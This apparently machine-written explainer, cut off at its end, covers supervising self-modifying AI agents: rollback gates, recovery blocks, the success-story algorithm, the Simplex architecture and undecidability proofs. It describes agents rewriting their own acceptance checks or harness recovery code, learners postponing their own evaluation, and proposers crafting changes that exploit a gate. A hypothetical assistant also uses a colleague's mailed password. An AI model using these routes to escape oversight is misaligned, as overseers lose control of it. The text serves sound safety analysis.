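# Supervisors that undo a self-modifying system's changes, and why it is hard to check that a property survives

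## Self-modification, rollback and what it means for a property to survive

Some AI systems can edit the software and data that determine how they behave. A language model agent, which takes actions such as sending mail or running code on someone's behalf, may write itself new instructions after a failure, store notes for later use, or rewrite its own tools. Some research systems also adjust the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. A self-modification, or change for short, is an edit that a system makes to its own code, instructions, memory or weights and that affects its later behaviour. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, calls an agent self-evolving when its own experience updates stored state in this way while it runs.

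One way to oversee a self-modifying system is to add a supervisor, a layer that decides whether each change persists and can restore an earlier version when a change appears to break a required property. Restoring a file is easy, but finding out whether the property still holds can be very hard, and in some cases provably impossible.

For example, an agent might work as an office assistant for an employee called Maria. It can read her mailbox, use her browser and edit the rule file that holds its working instructions. It must never use credentials (passwords, keys or access tokens) that belong to anyone but Maria. On Monday the company's expenses site rejects Maria's login, so the assistant fails to file her report. It then adds a rule to search the mailbox for a working login whenever a site rejects one. The rule is a sensible response to the failure, but Maria's colleague Tom once mailed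 her his password, so the assistant could end up using his credentials.

Stolen logins are a realistic worry. Kang and Kim (2026) recount in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* that agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model stole credentials when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Chen and colleagues also discuss the incident but do not treat self-modification as its cause.

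### One cycle of change and reversal

Before the new rule takes effect, the supervisor saves a restore point, a state it can return to later. The simplest restore point is a copy of Monday's rule file. A more careful supervisor also copies the assistant's memory, because notes the assistant writes under the new rule would otherwise remain after the rule is removed. The supervisor then applies the change and gathers evidence by testing the changed assistant on old tasks with dummy accounts or by watching it at work. Finally, it keeps the new rule file or restores the old one. Restoring an earlier version after a change has taken effect is called a rollback.

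The gate is the test a change must pass to persist. A gate that runs the new rule against a dummy mailbox can catch the assistant logging in as somebody else before it uses Tom's real password. If the supervisor instead installs the rule and watches, the first sign of trouble may be the forbidden login itself.

Working designs blur this distinction. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate built into a harness, the layer of prompts, rules, tools and code around a fixed AI model. The agent writes candidate rules, and the gate decides which ones to keep. A candidate rule has to be in force during its trial for the trial to measure its effects. The harness replays recorded sessions under the new rule if it has any, and otherwise applies the rule in three further sessions and counts failures. Without recorded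 sessions, the gate decides whether to keep a rule only after the rule has been used, so Maria's assistant could log in as Tom several times first.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, find that writers often conflate oversight with control, which they describe as exercised beforehand or in real time. By that description, a gate is a form of control, but a rollback after the damage is hard to count as one.

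### Overseeing changes rather than actions

Most oversight of agents concerns single actions. For example, a guard on the browser could compare every username with Maria's and block any that differ. A supervisor of changes instead examines the edit to the rule file. Here, "meta-oversight" means oversight of how a system changes itself, though the term has no settled use in the literature.

The guard on the browser would stop the assistant from entering Tom's password, whatever the rule file contained, as long as every login passed through the guard. Kang and Kim note that a monitor in a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted programs, blocks only what passes through it. An agent that can rewrite its tools may open a path that its designers never listed. A bad rule, unlike a single bad action, also keeps producing bad actions until someone removes it. Chen and colleagues observe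 that the same content may be harmless as passing context, unsafe as a stored memory and critical once it becomes part of a workflow rule. Tom's mail had no effect during the year it sat in the inbox, until the new rule made use of it.

Whether an edit counts as *self*-modification depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Koch (2026) argues in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* that any claim of self-modification must specify that boundary. If Maria's IT department rewrites the rule file, the assistant has been modified but has not modified itself. Koch also distinguishes three things a system might alter: a rule, the mechanism that revises rules, and the criterion that determines whether a revision succeeds. For the assistant, these would be the line about refused logins, the routine that turns failures into new lines, and the checklist that the gate applies to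 each new line.

The checklist matters most, because an assistant that can edit it can pass any rule, for instance by redefining a mailed password as a shared one. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) therefore treats a gate as meaningful only if it is immutable, is enforced from outside the system or by protected hardware, or can be changed only by edits that satisfy the same requirement as every other edit. Tayebati and colleagues put their evaluator, gate and records beyond the reach of the agent's tools. They also make the strong assumption that the agent is not trying to get around these safeguards.

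### Properties of text and properties of behaviour

A supervisor could search the rule file to check that it still contains the sentence "Never use another person's credentials". That is a textual property, because it concerns only the file's text. Maria's employer cares about a semantic property, which concerns what the assistant does. Either property can hold without the other. The new rule about refused logins leaves the sentence in place but breaks the requirement. Another edit might delete the sentence as redundant because the browser now holds only Maria's logins and the assistant has no other way to sign in. The requirement would still hold after that edit.

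Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes the same distinction with a more formal example. An algorithm can decide whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which is a structural property, whereas safety is a semantic one. Language models add a complication because the same model with the same rule file may act differently on two attempts at the same task. A requirement that a system never do something covers every possible run, including the rare ones.

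The credential requirement is also what computer scientists call a safety property, in a narrower sense than the everyday one. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of runs. A program has the property if all its possible runs lie in the set. A property $P$ is a safety property if, for every run $\sigma$ outside $P$, there is some $i$ such that $\sigma_i\beta$ lies outside $P$ for every continuation $\beta$, where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of $\sigma$. Less formally, if a run violates the property, it has done so by some identifiable point, and nothing later in the run can repair the violation.

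The assistant reaches that point when it submits Tom's password. No later step, including restoring the rule file, can undo that use. But a supervisor watching the run can at least observe the violation. This is not true of the requirement that the assistant eventually answer every message, which is a liveness property. However long Maria has waited, the answer could still come, so no finite period of silence proves a violation.

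Property preservation means that a property true of the system before a change is still true after it. Gumbau Mezquita distinguishes the static question of whether a fixed system has a property from the dynamic question of whether a property that holds now will still hold after the system's next change. A gate could in principle check the new version from scratch, but it is usually preferable to reuse what was established about the old one. This seems reasonable for an edit that concerns only the layout of meeting notes.

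It can also mislead, because rules interact. Suppose one rule requires the assistant to ask Maria for a working login whenever a site refuses hers, and another, added a month later, requires it to search her mailbox for any answer she doesn't supply within an hour. Each rule is harmless alone, but together they lead the assistant to search her mailbox for a login and find Tom's password. Tayebati and colleagues re-test the whole set of active rules for this reason.

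### Sound gates, complete gates and useless gates

A gate is sound if it rejects every change that breaks the property, and complete if it accepts every change that preserves it. These definitions follow the software engineer Bertrand Meyer, who in Communications of the ACM defines soundness as rejecting all violations and completeness as accepting all desirable cases. Meyer stresses that the terms are meaningless until someone has decided which cases are desirable. Here, the desirable cases are changes after which the assistant still never uses another person's credentials.

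The coding guidelines of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) swap the meanings of the two words, so a "complete" tool is one that finds every violation.

A gate that rejects every change is sound, since it never lets a bad one through, but it is useless because Maria's assistant would keep failing to file expenses. A gate that accepts every change is complete, since it never rejects a good one, but it is just as useless. A gate's usefulness depends on how much of one property it gives up to gain the other. Suppose that the assistant proposes 100 changes, of which 10 would break the requirement. A gate that rejects 30, including the 10 bad ones, is sound, and a third of its rejections are correct, but it blocks 20 harmless improvements. A gate that rejects all 100 is also sound, but only a tenth of its rejections are correct. Meyer calls this fraction precision. He thinks missed violations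 are worse than false alarms in principle, but adds that people abandon tools that raise too many false alarms.

### The halting problem

For programs in general, no gate can be both sound and complete and also always reach a verdict. The reason goes back to the halting problem, which is to determine from a program's text whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

Suppose that some procedure, H, always finishes and answers this question correctly for every program. We could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text and does the opposite of what H predicts. D would loop forever if H's answer was "stops", and stop if H's answer was "runs forever". Either way H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist. A yes-or-no question is undecidable when, as here, no procedure that always finishes answers it correctly in every case.

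Alan Turing's version of 1936, as Kang and Kim note, concerned whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, which is already close to asking whether an assistant will ever type Tom's password. The connection takes one step. Let a change instruct the assistant to run some harmless-looking program to its end and then log in as Tom. The assistant breaks the requirement exactly if that program stops, so a perfect gate would solve the halting problem. (Rice's theorem extends the limit to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.)

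Undecidability rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out proofs about individual programs. Meyer points out that an analyser can easily distinguish a loop that ends at once from one that never ends, and that analysers now give sound answers for very large classes of programs. According to Kang and Kim, a safety proof usually relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every step of the program, and rules out a violation. For example, the assistant's login routine will never submit Tom's password, however long the assistant runs, if the routine reads only from one password store, the store contains only Maria's credentials at the start, and no step can add to it.

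Without such a proof, the supervisor can conclude that the assistant is unsafe from one forbidden login, but can't conclude that it is safe even after a thousand clean days. The symbols in Kang and Kim's title are logicians' names for these two kinds of claim. A $\Sigma_1$ claim says that there is a case of something, so a single example proves it. A $\Pi_1$ claim says that something holds in all cases, so a list of examples proves it only if the list is known to be complete.

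### Questions that are decidable but expensive

Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking the halting problem does not apply to them. A machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, and a supervisor with enough time could examine every state that the machine can reach. But this is impractical even for a two-kilobyte rule file, which has 16,000 bits. The number of its possible contents has more than 4,800 digits.

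Complexity theory classifies questions by how the work of answering them grows with the size of the input, normally in the worst case, which is the hardest input of each size. A computation is quick if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. coNP is the class for which every "no" has such evidence. Whether the assistant behaves properly in its first thousand steps on every possible inbox is a coNP question, because one inbox on which it misbehaves is enough to show that the answer is "no". PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, however long the computation takes.

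PSPACE contains both of the other classes. Nobody knows a method that is fast in the worst case for the hardest problems in any of the three, and nobody has proved that none exists. Gumbau Mezquita argues that checking a safety property of one fixed, finite system is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. This describes the worst case, and the edits an assistant actually makes to its rule file may be far easier to check.

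### Three questions for the evidence

Undecidability limits how well a supervisor can tell whether an arbitrary change has broken the property. However, the changes it has to check are not arbitrary, and it may be able to reject the ones it cannot analyse.

The supervisor may not have enough time or computing power to check whether a property survives. A correct verdict that takes a month to compute is of little use to Maria's assistant. A faster verdict may rest on only a few test cases, none of which included a colleague's password in the mailbox.

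Reverting a change does not always undo its effects. The old rule file is restored exactly, but the expenses site still has a report filed under Tom's name, and the assistant's memory may hold a note that his password works. *Layered Mutability* (2026) uses the term "ratchet problem" for the way a late intervention becomes less effective as the consequences of a change spread from one layer of an agent to the next.

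## How systems that undo their own changes are built

For about fifty years, programs have been written to save their state, try something and go back if the result is bad. Horning, Lauer and colleagues (1974), in *A Program Structure for Error Detection and Recovery*, described a way to write programs that detect software errors and recover from them, using restart information that is saved automatically. Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, which first appeared in 1975, aimed such methods more at mistakes left in a system's design than at occasional hardware failures. A self-modification carries the same kind of risk, because it is a piece of design that nobody has used before.

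### Recovery blocks

The structure that came out of this work is the recovery block. It consists of an acceptance test and two or more routines that do the same job in different ways. For Maria's expenses, a programmer might write:

```
ensure    the report is filed, using only Maria's logins
by        the new routine
else by   last month's routine
else      signal a failure
```

The program saves a restore point when it enters the recovery block. It then runs the preferred routine and applies the acceptance test to the result. If the result passes, the program discards the restore point and continues. If the result fails, the program restores the saved state, runs the next routine and applies the same test again. If no routine passes, the block signals a failure to the code that called it, which may be part of a larger recovery block with its own alternative routines.

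A "recovery cache" stores a variable's old value when the block first overwrites it, so the program doesn't have to copy its whole memory each time. The time and memory this takes depend on how many variables the block changes. The programmer also doesn't have to decide in advance which variables to save.

Acceptance tests are usually weaker than the full requirement. A test for a sorting routine might check that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before. A routine that returned only zeros would pass. The programmer could add a check that the numbers still add up to the same total, but a routine that turned 1 and 5 into 3 and 3 would still pass.

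Alternatives that do less can weaken the test further. Suppose the last resort for Maria's report is a message asking her to file it herself. The test must now accept either a filed report or a message, so it no longer catches a new routine that sends messages when it should file the report. Shrivastava and Akinpelu, in *Fault-Tolerant Sequential Programming Using Recovery Blocks*, point out that a test shared by all the alternatives can be only as strong as the weakest one allows. They suggest putting a stricter check inside the preferred routine, which then fails if it doesn't pass.

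*Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983), a report for NASA, compares the assumptions behind recovery blocks, testing and proof. Testing relies on having enough test cases, while a proof relies on a correct description of the environment, the programming language and the computer. Recovery blocks rely on acceptance tests that recognise errors, and on routines that fail independently of one another and of the test. All three need a correct specification. Melliar-Smith recommends using all three together, because the specification is then the only weakness they share.

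He considers the most doubtful assumption behind recovery blocks to be that the routines fail independently. If two routines each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, both fail in only one run in a million. If the same misunderstanding causes both to fail, they fail together once in 1,000 runs and the second routine adds no protection. This is a serious concern for an agent that writes its own changes, because if one language model writes the new routine, the fallback and the test, and mistakes a password that Tom mailed to Maria for Maria's own, all three may contain the mistake.

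Melliar-Smith also distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which the system does not deliver the service its specification requires, an error is an incorrect piece of the system's state, and a fault is the cause of the error. When Maria's assistant logs in as Tom, the login is a failure, the note in its memory that Tom's password works is an error, and the rule that made it search the mailbox is a fault. A recovery block removes errors by restoring the state, but it leaves the faulty routine in place to run first next time. A supervisor of self-modification can also remove the fault if its restore point includes the rules.

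The theory did not originally cover such systems. Melliar-Smith defined "system" to exclude any that determine their own goals and algorithms, arguing that nobody yet understood them well enough to consider their reliability.

### The domino effect

Restoring a saved state is straightforward when a program works alone. But suppose Maria's assistant exchanges messages with a bookkeeping agent in the finance department. Both start from a saved state at 8:00. The assistant saves its state again at 9:00 and 11:00, and the bookkeeping agent does so at 10:00. The bookkeeping agent sends messages at 8:30 and 10:30, and the assistant sends messages at 9:30 and 11:30.

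At noon the assistant fails its acceptance test and returns to its state at 11:00. The bookkeeping agent now holds an 11:30 message that the restored assistant has no record of sending, so the bookkeeping agent must return to 10:00. That undoes its 10:30 message, which the assistant had already received by 11:00, so the assistant must go back to 9:00. That undoes the assistant's 9:30 message and forces the bookkeeping agent back to 8:00, which undoes the bookkeeping agent's 8:30 message and forces the assistant back to 8:00 too. Both agents lose all their work since 8:00 because of one failed test, although every restore point was intact.

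Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, trace the name "domino effect" for this problem to the 1975 paper. The same paper proposed a remedy called a conversation. Processes that need to exchange messages save their states together, communicate only within the group, and leave only when all of them have passed their tests. If one fails, they all return to the common starting point, and no message from outside the group can force them back further. The drawback is that fast processes have to wait for slow ones.

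Shin and Lee (1984), in *Evaluation of Error Recovery Blocks Used for Cooperating Processes*, found the same trade-off between autonomy and safety. Processes that set their restore points independently have the most freedom, but a rollback can then spread without limit. In 1983, Melliar-Smith still called the recovery of interacting processes a major problem area.

A conversation also requires every participant to be able to go back. Returning Maria's assistant to its 8:00 state doesn't return the expenses site to its own, and Tom cannot unread a message. Johnson's lecture notes, *Software Design Techniques*, raise the equivalent problem for machinery. A failed module may already have acted on the equipment it controls, and restoring a snapshot of the software doesn't reverse that.

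### The success-story algorithm

A recovery block restores data and leaves the program's code alone. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) applied a similar idea to a program that changes its own behavior. The program receives numerical rewards from its surroundings. Its policy is a set of numbers that determine the probability of each possible action, and some actions alter the policy itself. Time never restarts, and time spent on learning counts the same as time spent on anything else.

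The success-story algorithm decides which alterations survive:

1. Before an action changes part of the policy, the learner copies the old values onto a stack, a store from which the newest entry always comes off first.
2. At certain moments an evaluation begins. The algorithm looks for the newest tag on the stack. A tag records the time and the total reward at an earlier evaluation, and the changes made after that evaluation lie above it.
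3. The algorithm computes the average reward per step since the newest tag. It compares this with the average since the tag below it or, if there is none, since the start of the learner's life.
4. If the newer average is higher, the changes stay and the algorithm adds a tag for the present moment. Otherwise it restores the old values saved above the newest tag, deletes that tag and repeats the comparison with the tags that remain.

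Let $R(t)$ be the total reward up to step $t$, and let $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_k$ be the times of the tags that survive an evaluation at step $t$. The algorithm guarantees that

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_k)}{t-t_k}.$$

The average reward since each surviving change is higher than both the average since any earlier surviving change and the average since the start.

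Suppose the learner has earned a total reward of 30 by step 100, an average of 0.30 per step. It made change 1 at step 40, when its total was 8, and change 2 at step 80, when its total was 23. It made each change straight after an evaluation. Since change 2 it has earned 7 in 20 steps, or 0.35 per step. Since change 1 it has earned 22 in 60 steps, or about 0.367 per step. The algorithm undoes change 2 because 0.35 is lower than 0.367. It then keeps change 1 because 0.367 is higher than the lifetime average of 0.30.

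The algorithm undid change 2 even though the learner earned more per step after it than over its whole life. Between steps 40 and 80 the learner earned 0.375 per step, so change 2 coincided with a slight decline. The change may not have caused the decline, since the tasks in the last 20 steps may have been harder. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm's only evidence about each change is the average reward since the learner made it.

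A bad change can also survive because a good one follows it. Suppose the total at step 80 had been 10 instead of 23. The learner would then have earned 0.2 per step before change 1, 0.05 per step between the changes, and 1.0 per step after change 2. At step 100, the averages are 0.30 since the start, 0.367 since change 1 and 1.0 since change 2. Each average is higher than the one before it, as the algorithm requires, so both changes stay. The algorithm deliberately credits early changes for later success, because an early change may have made a later one possible. But the averages would be the same if change 1 had only done harm.

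In one experiment, an agent had to find goals in a maze of 23 by 23 squares. It started with four goals and received a harder one after every ten rounds until there were seven. The agent searched for programs that led to a goal and, after each success, raised the probability of the instructions it had used. With the success-story algorithm, it needed 873,000 steps over 40 rounds, compared with 1.82 million without it, and ended with 63 changes in force instead of 996.

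Much of the gain came when the agent moved from the fifth goal to the sixth. Success at the fifth had shifted its probabilities so strongly towards one solution that the sixth became hard to find. Without enough new reward, the average reward since the recent changes fell over time, and the algorithm undid those changes until the search became easier again.

In another experiment, the learner built its own sequences of changes from simple instructions. It made about 500,000 changes while learning a series of increasingly difficult mathematical functions, and only about 200 remained at the end. These good results support the algorithm more strongly as a method of learning than as a method of oversight, because the measure of success was how fast the learner earned reward, and the algorithm uses the same quantity to select changes.

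If the reward for Maria's assistant is the number of expense reports it files, the rule about searching the mailbox could easily pass, because Tom's password lets more reports go through and the average rises. A penalty for using the password would help only if something else detected the forbidden login. The algorithm also restores only the policy, not the learner's other internal state or its surroundings.

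The inequalities describe only the past, so keeping a change relies on the assumption that what has been useful so far will remain useful. Schmidhuber and colleagues state that no method can guarantee, in every environment, that reward will keep rising in each interval or that the learner will find the best policy. Later evaluations test the surviving changes again, so any of them can still be undone.

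The learner can also partly control when these evaluations happen. In the experiment with mathematical functions, an instruction ended each series of changes, and the next evaluation came only after a certain number of further rewards. Schmidhuber and colleagues note that the learner can use such instructions to protect itself temporarily from evaluation and reversal. They allow this because rewards may arrive long after the actions that earned them, and no fixed timetable suits every task. But this control weakens supervision, because a change that stopped all rewards would also postpone the evaluation that could reverse it.

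### The Simplex architecture

Melliar-Smith had already described how recovery blocks could make it safer to introduce new behaviour. Engineers would first develop a simple flight-control program and its acceptance test, and validate both at great expense, for instance by formal proof. That program could then serve as the fallback for later, more ambitious versions. But by the time a new version has finished running and failed a test, it may be too late to save the aircraft.

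The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), applies the test earlier. It has a complex controller that performs well but is unverified, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. The complex controller normally runs the machine, but the switch hands control to the simple one before the machine reaches a state in which the simple one could no longer keep it safe.

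For example, a train approaches the end of a track at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 200 metres to stop. The switch checks the train once a second, and in that time the complex controller could, at worst, speed it up by 1 metre per second. By the next check the train might have travelled 20.5 metres and reached 21 metres per second, and it would then need 220.5 metres to stop. The switch must therefore hand over to the brakes when 241 metres remain. At 230 metres immediate braking would still work, but one more second under the complex controller could make a crash unavoidable.

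More generally, let $S$ be the set of safe states. The recovery region $R$ is a set of states inside $S$ from which the simple controller will always keep the machine in $S$. At each check, the switch lets the complex controller continue only if every state the machine could reach by the next check lies in $R$. If the machine starts in $R$, it can never leave $S$, because either it stays in $R$ until the next check or the simple controller takes over from a state in $R$.

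Engineers often find a recovery region with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity $V$ that never increases while the simple controller operates the system. If every state with $V$ below some limit is safe, those states form a recovery region, because $V$ cannot rise above the limit under that controller. The condition that $V$ is below the limit is therefore an invariant.

The argument doesn't depend on the complex controller's code. That controller could rewrite itself every hour, and the machine would remain safe as long as the switch, the sensors and the simple controller worked and the complex controller couldn't interfere with them. Engineers need to know only what the complex controller could do to the machine before the next check. They don't have to predict what it will do, so the halting problem isn't an obstacle.

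The trade-off is that the switch sometimes acts unnecessarily. At 241 metres, for example, the complex controller might have been about to brake anyway. The switch is therefore sound but not complete, in the terms used for gates.

The guard on Maria's browser resembles a Simplex switch whose fallback is to stop and ask her. Doing nothing is usually safe for an office assistant, unlike for an aircraft. However, a recovery region is much harder to draw around everything else the assistant does. Engineers can use physics to calculate how far a train can travel in a second, but they have no equation to predict which friendly message to Tom will lead him to send his password.

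### The same parts in agents that edit their harness

Current agents that edit their harness mostly borrow from the first two designs. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a general cycle in which an agent uses feedback from its own runs to revise its harness. A new version may contain rewritten internal checks, but it can't alter the final assessment that scores it. If no revision passes, the existing harness stays in use. The Self-Healing Harness of Tayebati and colleagues and the Darwin Gödel Machine both fit this pattern. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents modify themselves and a benchmark scores the results.

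A recovery block checks the result every time a routine runs, whereas a harness gate tests a change on a sample of tasks and then lets it affect many later tasks, perhaps with occasional retesting.

Wei and colleagues also describe systems that let an agent revise the harness's control code, including the code for recovering from errors and for stopping a run. Such an agent might damage its own ability to undo changes, unless a copy is kept outside the part it can edit.

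| Design | What the test examines | When | What comes back after a failed test | Who holds the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery block | The result of one run of a routine | After the routine finishes, before the program relies on the result | The program's data as they stood on entry; another routine then runs | The programmer, in code separate from the routines |
| Success-story algorithm | Average reward since each surviving change | After the change has taken effect, at moments the learner can influence | The earlier values of the policy | Fixed code outside the policy |
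| Simplex architecture | Whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe | At every check, before the machine leaves the recovery region | No earlier state; the simple controller takes over | A switch beyond the complex controller's reach |
| Self-Healing Harness (Tayebati and colleagues) | Scores on up to five replayed sessions, or failures in three new ones | While the new rule is provisionally in force | The rule set without the new rule | An evaluator and gate outside the agent's tools |
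| General harness cycle (Wei and colleagues) | Scores of the revised harness on tasks | Before later runs adopt the revision | The existing harness, which stays in use | A final assessment that revisions cannot alter |

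## Proofs that no procedure can decide every change in advance

Most of the tests in these designs measure something narrower than the requirement itself, such as the result of one run or the scores on a few sessions. A supervisor could instead try to work out from the text of a change, before applying it, whether the requirement will still hold. Several proofs show that no procedure can do this for every change. They make different assumptions about the system before the change, which affect how much a supervisor can conclude from each proof.

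### Rice's theorem

A program computes a partial function, meaning that for each input the program either stops with an output or runs forever. For an assistant, the input can be everything it has received so far and the output its next action. A semantic property corresponds to a set $P$ of partial functions, and a program has the property if the function it computes is in $P$. The property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

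According to Rice's theorem, no procedure that always finishes can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. Rice (1953) worked with sets of numbers that a program can list, and summed up the result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* as "no nontrivial class is completely recursive", where "completely recursive" roughly means decidable.

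The proof turns any procedure that decides the property into one that solves the halting problem. Let $Z$ be a program that never outputs anything. Suppose that $Z$ lacks the property, and let $Q$ be a program that has it. Number all possible machines, and for each machine $i$ write a program $M_i$. Given any input, $M_i$ first runs machine $i$. If machine $i$ stops, $M_i$ ignores the result and treats the input exactly as $Q$ would.

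If machine $i$ stops, $M_i$ computes the same function as $Q$ and so has the property. If machine $i$ runs forever, $M_i$ never outputs anything, like $Z$, and so lacks the property. A procedure that could decide whether $M_i$ has the property could therefore also decide whether machine $i$ stops.

If $Z$ has the property, the same argument works with a $Q$ that lacks it. For example, $Z$ meets the credential requirement, because a program that never acts never uses Tom's password.

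### A safe assistant with an undecidable next version

Rice's theorem concerns a program considered by itself. A supervisor of changes usually has more information, which may include a proof that the current version is safe and an exact description of how the system produces its next version. Even with both, no procedure can decide in every case whether the next version is safe.

We can define a separate assistant for each whole number $i$. Assistant $i$ files Maria's reports with Maria's logins, keeps the number $i$ in its memory and does nothing else. They differ only in the stored number, so one short proof shows that all of them are safe. They also share one update routine. After the update, assistant $i$ still files reports, but between tasks it runs machine $i$ one step further. If machine $i$ ever stops, the assistant logs in as Tom.

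The updated assistant is safe if and only if machine $i$ never stops. Suppose some procedure could take any assistant already known to be safe and its update routine, and always correctly determine whether the next version would be safe. That procedure would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

The difficulty in this argument comes from an update that gives control to an arbitrary program. An assistant that downloads and runs scripts does something similar. The argument holds even if there is no doubt about the current version and the update routine is not secret.

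### The set PRESERVE

Gumbau Mezquita tries to prove a more general result, about a whole class of update rules. He represents self-modification by a function $\Phi$ that a computer can always evaluate. It takes the text of a program, $x$, and returns the text of the next version, $\Phi(x)$. If $\varphi_x$ is the partial function that program $x$ computes, then

$$\text{PRESERVE}_{\Phi,P} = \{x : \varphi_x \in P \iff \varphi_{\Phi(x)} \in P\}.$$

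A program belongs to this set if it has the property both before and after the change, or at neither time. An unsafe system that stays unsafe therefore counts as preserving safety, but one that the change makes safe does not.

Theorem 7 in his paper shows that PRESERVE is undecidable under three assumptions:

- Programs that compute the same function have next versions that also compute the same function.
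- The program that never outputs anything lacks the property, and so does its next version.
- At least one program has the property and loses it in the change.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to a new set of programs, PRESERVE. Under the first assumption, whether a program belongs to PRESERVE depends only on the function it computes. The silent program belongs to the set and the program that loses the property does not, so membership is a non-trivial semantic property and is therefore undecidable.

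This proof is correct, but its assumptions exclude many cases of interest. The first assumption excludes update rules under which two assistants that behave identically today may write different rules tomorrow because they stored different notes. The second excludes plain prohibitions, such as the credential requirement, because a silent program satisfies them. The second restriction is easy to remove, since the proof needs only one program inside PRESERVE and one outside it.

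A more serious problem is that Corollary 4 does not follow from Theorem 7, although Gumbau Mezquita presents it as an immediate consequence. The corollary states that no algorithm can take a system already known to be safe and decide whether it will be safe after its next change. One of his own examples contradicts this. In that example, the property is that a program gives an output for every input, and the change makes the program answer only the input 0. Every program that had the property loses it, so a procedure that always answers "no" is correct for every system known to have the property.

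In this example, no program has the property after the change, so PRESERVE consists of exactly the programs that lacked it before. PRESERVE is still undecidable, but only because no procedure can decide which programs had the property before the change.

Gumbau Mezquita also sketches a direct reduction from the halting problem, which has the same gap. The reduction builds a program that behaves like a chosen safe program if a given machine stops, and otherwise stays silent forever, which counts as unsafe. A supervisor who already knew that the constructed program was safe would also know that the machine stops, so there would be nothing left to decide.

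The assistants with stored numbers fill part of the gap because they are all safe at the start, but their update routine reads the number from memory, so it may not satisfy Theorem 7's first assumption. A simple arithmetical example satisfies all three assumptions. It uses programs that take a whole number and return a whole number. The property is that the program always returns a number and never returns 13, and the change adds 1 to every number returned. Given the input $n$, program $r_i$ runs machine $i$ for $n$ steps, then returns 12 if the machine has stopped and 20 if it hasn't.

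Every $r_i$ has the property before the change. After the change, its possible answers are 13 and 21, so it keeps the property if and only if machine $i$ never stops. No algorithm can therefore decide, for this update rule, whether a system known to be safe will remain safe. The first claim in Corollary 4 holds for only some update rules, and the assumptions of Theorem 7 do not determine which.

In Corollary 4, Gumbau Mezquita also makes the broader claim that an algorithm can certify continued safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. The same example refutes this. A program that always answers 20 becomes one that always answers 21, then 22, and so on. Its behaviour changes at every step, yet one line of arithmetic proves that it will never answer 13. His conclusion that only narrow AI can have lasting certified safety therefore goes beyond what he proves. He relies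 on Theorem 7 again when he argues that towers of supervisors cannot help.

### A candidate that does the opposite of the verdict

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) start from the gate instead of the update rule, and ask whether it can recognise improvements, meaning new agents $q$ with a higher true score than the current agent $p$. Their simplest score, $J$, is 1 if a program stops on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The gate, which they call a certifier, must always reach a verdict. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

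Let the current agent always output 0, so that its score is 0. The proposed replacement is this program:

```
on input 0:
    run the gate on (current agent, this program)
    if the gate accepts:   output 0
    if the gate rejects:   output 1
```

The gate always either accepts or rejects the candidate. If it accepts, the candidate outputs 0 and is no improvement, so the gate is not sound. If it rejects, the candidate outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

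The candidate needs its own text to run the gate on itself. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that this is possible. For any computable way of rewriting program texts, some program behaves exactly like its own rewritten version. Here, the rewriting inserts a program's text into the template above.

The argument also applies to property preservation. A candidate could use only Maria's logins if the gate rejects it and Tom's if the gate accepts it, so a gate meant to accept exactly the safe candidates would be wrong about this one. Moser and colleagues note that their construction needs only a score that depends on behaviour alone and two possible behaviours with different scores.

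They acknowledge that this first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They add an explicit example of a change that defeats a given gate, which they regard as a formal counterpart of an agent exploiting its evaluator. A proposer could learn to predict a gate by querying it, recording past verdicts or reading a reviewer's comments. They extend the proof to systems in which separate agents propose and review changes, since one program can simulate all the agents and the messages between them.

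Preventing the proposer from learning anything about the gate would rule out this candidate, but a perfect gate would still be impossible. The assistants with stored numbers never consult a gate. A simple program could propose their updates one after another, for $i = 0, 1, 2$ and so on, and no gate that always finishes could judge all of them correctly.

### Searching for one good change

A supervisor might not need to judge every proposal if it can pick one improvement from a list. Moser and colleagues consider a searcher that receives the current agent and the code of the program that generates the proposals. The searcher must always finish, and it may return only a proposal from the list or the answer "none found". It is sound if every proposal it returns is an improvement. It is weakly complete if it returns a proposal whenever the list contains an improvement, so it may overlook other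 improvements as long as it finds one.

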